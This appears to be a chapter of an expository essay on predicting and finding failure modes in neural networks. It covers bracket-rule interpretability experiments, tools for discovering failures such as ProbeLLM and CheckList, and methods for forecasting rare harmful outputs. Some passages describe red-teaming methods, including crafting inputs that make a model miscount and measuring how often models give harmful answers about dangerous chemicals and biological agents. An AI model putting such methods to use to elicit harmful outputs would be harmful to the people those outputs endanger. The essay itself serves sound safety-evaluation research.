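Researchers already knew how the price-range network solved its task. It is harder to work out which rule a network has learned when its training examples fit more than one. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this problem deliberately in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small networks to label strings of brackets as true or false, using examples that fit two rules. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, meaning that each closing bracket comes after the opening bracket it matches.

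| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Role in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training example, labelled true |
| ((() | No | No | Training example, labelled false |
|)( | Yes | No | Appears only in the final test |

All the networks labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings like the one in the bottom row. Of the 270 networks, 66 labelled every string true, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, in line with the nesting rule. Many of the others fell in between.

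Eighteen networks followed a third rule that the researchers had not planned for, labelling a string true if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets about half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

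The researchers wanted to predict each network's rule from its activity on familiar strings alone. They looked at its attention heads, parts of the network that determine how much each bracket contributes to the next step. In "())(", the third bracket breaks the nesting rule, because by then more brackets have closed than opened. Many familiar false strings contain such brackets too. Some heads consistently gave them either more or less attention than other brackets.

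These heads were a good sign that a network would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the new strings false. But 32% of the networks that labelled most of the new strings false had no such head, so checking for one would have missed them.

Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out networks. They compared the nesting heads with general statistics about attention, such as the most attention any bracket received, and with the training settings alone, which were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table gives the AUC-ROC for predicting which networks follow the nesting rule.

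| Information used | Familiar combinations of settings | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the forecaster had seen other networks with the same settings, it could predict failures without looking at internal activity. For example, no single-layer network learned the nesting rule. When the combination of layers and weight decay was new, predictions from the settings were barely better than guessing, but the internal activity still helped.

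The general statistics did as well as the nesting heads without using the idea of nesting. However, the program that used them had to learn from other networks whose behaviour on the new strings was already known, so someone must first have tested similar networks in the new setting. The same is true of the lines that relate one accuracy score to another.

### When removing the pattern helps

To test whether the heads caused the networks to follow the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks whose heads had focused, on the new strings, on the brackets that break the nesting rule then followed the rule less well, while networks whose heads had focused on the remaining brackets followed the rule better. Yet both types of head were common in networks that followed the rule.

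A pattern can therefore predict a behaviour while working against it, just as fire engines outside a building are good evidence of a fire they are helping to put out. A researcher who accepted only causal explanations of the nesting rule would have rejected a useful predictor.

This result is weakened by the fact that the forecasts used heads identified on familiar strings, while the surprising improvement appeared for heads identified on new ones. About a quarter of the heads switched from one type to the other between the familiar and new strings. When the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a forecaster would have to, removing either type tended to make the networks follow the nesting rule less well.

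A second experiment supports the conclusion more directly. Li and colleagues studied 79 larger networks that turn English sentences into questions. The training sentences fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

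In 59 of the networks, at least one head in the first three layers paid particular attention to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences. Having such a head predicted that a network would prefer the correct rule, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. But disrupting these heads changed the networks' behaviour on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and had no effect on familiar ones, so the networks apparently didn't need this attention pattern.

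These experiments suggest that a forecaster does not need a causal account of how the network works. A correlation can be enough, as when someone uses a barometer to forecast storms, but it can fail when conditions change. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 for new training settings may be an example.

Causal experiments on familiar data have a similar weakness. Evening out the attention in the bracket networks had a much larger effect on new strings than on familiar ones, where accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average. Testing only familiar strings would therefore have understated how much the heads matter. The size of a network's drop on familiar strings also only weakly predicted how much it would change on new ones (a correlation of 0.24). The networks may have had other ways of solving familiar cases that did not work on unusual ones.

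Both experiments also gave the forecaster a large advantage, because the researchers had built the training data around two known rules. They knew which strings the rules would answer differently and what kind of attention to look for. With that knowledge, anyone could have run a network on "())(" and read its answer. The rule based on the opening bracket was not one of those two, and the researchers found it by looking at the networks' answers to new strings. They acknowledge that interpretable patterns will be harder to find in real systems, where nobody knows the possible rules in advance.

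### From a mechanism to a trick

A forecaster who understands a mechanism well enough may be able to predict a failure that nobody had anticipated. David Wu's explanation of how KataGo counts liberties is only a partial example, because people had already seen the program misjudge rings. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) started with the mechanism instead. They studied how a language model keeps count of characters, then used what they learned to construct text that makes it miscount. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee's team inspected the model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way in which it should fail, and confirmed their explanation with a kind of visual illusion.

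Suppose a hypothetical model has to start a new line after 40 characters, and it counts from wherever its attention heads detect the last line break. If those heads also respond to some rare symbol, putting the symbol 30 characters into a line should restart the count, and the model would let the line run to about 70 characters. Nobody could predict this from the rule "start a new line after 40 characters", and an ordinary test would miss the problem if it rarely included the symbol.

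This is the third clerk's kind of prediction, and it was risky because the model might have counted correctly anyway. Knowing a mechanism can sometimes help people find a failure mode, but we can't infer from one successful illusion how many of a model's other failures they could find this way. Counting characters is also a narrow task with an obvious right answer. It would be much harder to trace how a model decides whether a contract is fair.

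### Could a forecaster manage from outside?

Some people might go further and argue that predicting a system's behaviour in new situations is impossible without looking inside it. The bracket networks seem to support this. Their answers to familiar strings don't reveal which rule they follow, so the difference between the networks must be in their internal numbers.

But a forecaster can find evidence of that difference elsewhere. The number of layers and the weight decay predicted the rule better than the attention heads did, as long as the combination was familiar. In other cases, people predicted failures from the training data or the training goal, as McCoy and colleagues did for rare ciphers. Anyone who can produce an example of the new situation can also test the system on it without understanding its internals.

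The argument for using internal evidence is more convincing when a user does not know how a company trained its system and cannot recreate the situation that worries them, such as an emergency that has never happened. Internal evidence might then be the best available. But the same user will often lack access to the internals as well, since many companies do not release their networks.

Internal activity on familiar inputs is also limited evidence about new ones. In the 18 networks that judged new strings by their opening bracket, whatever produced that rule had no noticeable effect on familiar strings, so a forecaster who studied only those strings could easily have missed it. A network's complete set of internal numbers determines what it will do with any input, but for a large network the only practical way to work this out is usually to run it on that input, which means testing the network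 instead of predicting its behavior.

Even someone who could predict a network's output perfectly would need to know what the task requires to predict its failures. Labeling "())(" true is a mistake if the parentheses must nest properly, but not if the task only requires equal numbers of "(" and ")", and we can't determine which rule applies from the network or its training examples.

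## Can systematic testing find failure modes first?

Testers can run a network on thousands of inputs and collect its mistakes instead of predicting what it will do with a new input. A single mistake doesn't establish a failure mode, because it may be a fluke, and even if it isn't, it doesn't show which other inputs are at risk. To identify a failure mode, a tester has to work out what the mistakes have in common and which similar inputs the network handles correctly.

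### From wrong answers to a failure mode

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, automate this work for language models. Their program, ProbeLLM, starts with questions from five published tests and proceeds as follows:

1. It searches for failures. A language model writes new questions, checks the right answers by running code or searching the web, and puts the questions to the model under test.
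2. It groups the failures by how the model went wrong.
3. It pairs failures at the edge of each group with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly.
4. It gives a language model these pairs and some typical failures, and asks for a description of what the group has in common.

A new question either covers a topic that the search has not reached or varies an earlier question, for example by changing a name. To decide which earlier question to build on, the program gives each one a priority:

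priority = share of failures so far + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has built on the question, N is the same count for the question it was derived from, and β sets how much the search favours rarely used questions. Suppose A and B come from the same question, which the search has built on 24 times. A has led to 10 failures in 20 attempts and B to 1 failure in 4. If β is 0.6, A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.78. The search returns to B because four attempts are too few to rule it out.

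Grouping failures by topic would hide many failure modes. A model might get a question about train timetables and one about cooking times wrong for the same reason, such as adding minutes incorrectly when the total passes an hour. ProbeLLM therefore has a language model describe each error, converts the question and description together into a list of numbers, and looks for dense clusters of these lists.

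Comparing failures with similar successes keeps the description of a failure mode from becoming too broad. Suppose a group of failures consists of wrong answers about the number of days between two dates. If the correct answers to the most similar questions all concern periods without a 29 February, the failure mode probably involves leap days rather than dates in general.

One real group of failures came from database design. Asked to design a library's database, a model created a separate table for authors but also kept the author's name in the books table, so correcting a name would mean changing it in two places. ProbeLLM described the general pattern as copying familiar designs without checking whether they follow the rules.

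### Are the groups real?

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 questions for each of the five tests. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 90% of the answers were wrong. The search concentrates on questions that models tend to get wrong, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary users would see a failure. For four of the models, the table compares groups of failures on the original tests with groups of failures found by the search.

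| Model | Groups on original tests | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

Llama had about 240 grouped failures in both cases, so the larger number of groups doesn't simply reflect more failures. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM gives a finer and more varied picture. But the search itself may have produced some of the groups. If a program writes ten variations of one failed question, the resulting failures will lie close together whatever caused them, and a method that looks for dense clusters will group them.

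Five people with training in computer science checked the results. In an "intruder test", they saw four failures from one group and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also gave the descriptions average ratings of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness.

Other checks were less reassuring. In the five models for which the paper reports this figure, 32% to 51% of failures belonged to no group. The researchers also varied the grouping method's settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. They call this stable, but at 55%, a typical setting separates almost half of these pairs.

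The reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. If the other 6% are wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly will be marked wrong on them. For a model with a measured error rate of 30%, up to a fifth of the apparent failures could come from such questions.

None of these checks shows that a description predicts new failures. To test that, someone could check whether the model fails more often on new questions that fit the description than on similar new questions that don't. Huang and colleagues don't report such a test. *TRUE* (2026) comes closer by adding a suspected failure mode to problems that a model solved, removing it from problems that the model got wrong, and measuring the effect on the answers.

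Some failure modes are simple enough to write as a rule that a computer can check. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a small model writing code for a compiler kept using three operations that don't exist. A one-line filter for these operations matched 35% of its errors. The best three of 20 filters caught 51.7%, and all 20 together caught about 74%. The remaining errors matched none of the filters, much like ProbeLLM's ungrouped failures.

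### Slices and checklists

Researchers were looking for groups of errors in image classifiers before language models could describe those groups. A "slice" is a group of examples that share some characteristic. For instance, a classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs may rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, and therefore perform poorly on the slice of patients without a drain.

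In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a network that represents images and phrases in the same space of numbers. Their program finds regions of this space where a classifier makes many errors, then names each region with a nearby phrase. They tested it on 1,235 cases they had created, each with a known weak slice, meaning a group of images the classifier handles poorly, such as a rare kind of image or one with many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name in 35% of the cases.

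The researchers built these slices from labels already in the data, so the score doesn't show how often Domino would find a weakness that nobody had a label for. Domino also looks for slices that match a concept people understand. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) similarly aims for slices that are as coherent as possible, so that they are easier to interpret. This helps people repair a classifier, but some of a network's failures may share nothing that people have a word for.

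The name a tester gives a slice can also be too broad. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does no worse than usual on the full set of examples that fit the slice's name. For example, a program might find forty misclassified photographs of dogs in snow, and a tester might name the slice "snow" even though the classifier handles most snowy photographs well.

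For text, people wrote the tests by hand. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a grid of things to test. Its rows are abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events. Its columns are three types of test: simple cases with known answers, changes to an input that should leave the answer the same, and changes that should move the answer in a known direction. Testers can use the last two types without knowing the right answer for the original input.

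CheckList tests exposed failures in commercial systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Changing a place name changed the output of Google's system for 20.8% of tweets. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't," Google's system failed 90.4% of the time, and Microsoft's and Amazon's failed every time. In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. The systems date from 2019, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of current models.

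Language models now do much of this work. *VISLIX* (2025) uses one to suggest keywords for slices of images. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts with hypotheses about what leads to errors and tests statistically whether errors increase as an image fits a hypothesis better. For text, programs such as ProbeLLM write the questions that CheckList's users had to think of themselves.

### Forecasting the worst case

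Some failures are too rare to find with a few hundred questions. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, and finding no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from such a test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure.

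A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different answers. Let p be the chance that a request leads to the unwanted answer. Jones and colleagues turn each p into a score that rises with p:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Let Q(n) be the score that only one request in n reaches. For large n, they assume that

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. The formula holds for one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and they argue informally for expecting it here.

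The line implies that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent of p by the same proportion, as in this invented example.

| Number of requests | Highest p to expect | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 10<sup>−2.67</sup> |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 10<sup>−1.78</sup> |

The first two rows come from the test and the others from the line. Each exponent is two-thirds of the one before. A developer who saw no dangerous answers to 1,000 requests would expect the riskiest of 100,000 requests to produce a dangerous answer about once in 60 tries.

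To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each request, they measured the chance that several Claude models from 2024 would give a particular harmful answer. Using 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests.

The tail method's forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time. The tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three powers of ten on average, so a developer shouldn't rely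 on a single forecast.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled many answers to each request and counted any that contained the key information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5. When the highest p was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four. This hit rate doesn't measure how often the method gave false alarms.

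The method assumes that requests in use come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when this assumption fails, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends the approach to 7,725 requests, made by paraphrasing 309 questions, and uses 30% of them to forecast the risk of the rest. Next year's requests may differ from this year's by much more than paraphrasing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the system so that forecasts of its tail risk become more accurate.

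One way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from records of past use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, keep the beginning of each and let a new model write the next reply. They then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each will be. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at any data from its release. OpenAI also reports surprisingly accurate forecasts from a public collection of conversations, which outside researchers could use.

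Such a simulation can still miss requests that people make only because the new model is more capable. It may also miss problems that build up over several of the new model's replies, since the model writes only one.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the simulation also gives poor estimates for very rare failures. Their method, RareTrap, generates artificial prompts and estimates the probability of a rare behaviour in stages. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold, 10% of similar prompts that passed the first also pass the second, and 30% of those show the full behaviour, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The researchers used RareTrap to estimate, from as few as 200 prompts, how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. But the estimates varied substantially with how the prompts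 were generated, and the researchers caution against reading them as rates in actual use.

### What the tester already knows

All these methods depend on choices that require some knowledge of the task. In CheckList, for example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet should not change a system's judgment of whether the tweet is positive. But if the system is judging whether two questions mean the same thing, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one of them should make the answer "no". A program can swap the names without understanding either task, but a person must specify the expected result. In causal terms, the tester intervenes on the place name and relies on the small part of the causal graph that shows whether the name affects the answer.

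The features used for grouping also influence which failure modes a tester finds. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to sort errors by the missing skill, with a limit on the number of categories. *FailureScope* (2026) groups 1,253 hard tasks mainly by which of 18 models fail on them. The resulting 25 groups cut across the original tests, and a statistical check found more structure than the models' overall failure rates could explain. This method requires less knowledge of the tasks, but someone still has to work out what the tasks in a group have in common.

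ProbeLLM uses a language model to write its test questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% wrong, and its failures formed 6 groups. When the older Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, Gemini got 56% wrong, and its failures formed 11 groups. Even though some of the difference may come from wrong reference answers, the number of failure modes found depends on which model writes the questions.

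Finally, systematic testing requires a definition of error. If Epic had tested its first sepsis model only against hospital bills and the times when clinicians acted, even a thorough search would not have identified a failure when both the model and the clinicians missed a case.

Testers often need very little causal knowledge of the task, although defenders of causal models can say that testing relies on it throughout. Knowing that a place name shouldn't matter is much easier than knowing what makes a customer happy, and it doesn't tell the tester which systems will fail. The program that beat KataGo found the ring attack with little more than the rules of Go and a way to tell who had won. Testing can find failure modes that nobody suspected if the search includes inputs that trigger them and the tester can recognise a wrong answer.

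A search can miss a failure even when it covers every input. The harbour office's program has only two inputs, a low needle or one that isn't low, so a tester can easily try both, and the office's records would show that the program gives the best response to each. More input testing won't reveal the problem, because whether a warning is false depends on the weather at the time of the reading. The tester has to imagine a day when the needle is low but the pressure isn't, and anyone who thinks of separating the two has already used part of the causal graph.

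The pneumonia model has the same problem. A tester could try any number of invented patients with asthma, and the model's low risk estimates would still look right when compared with records of patients treated in intensive care.
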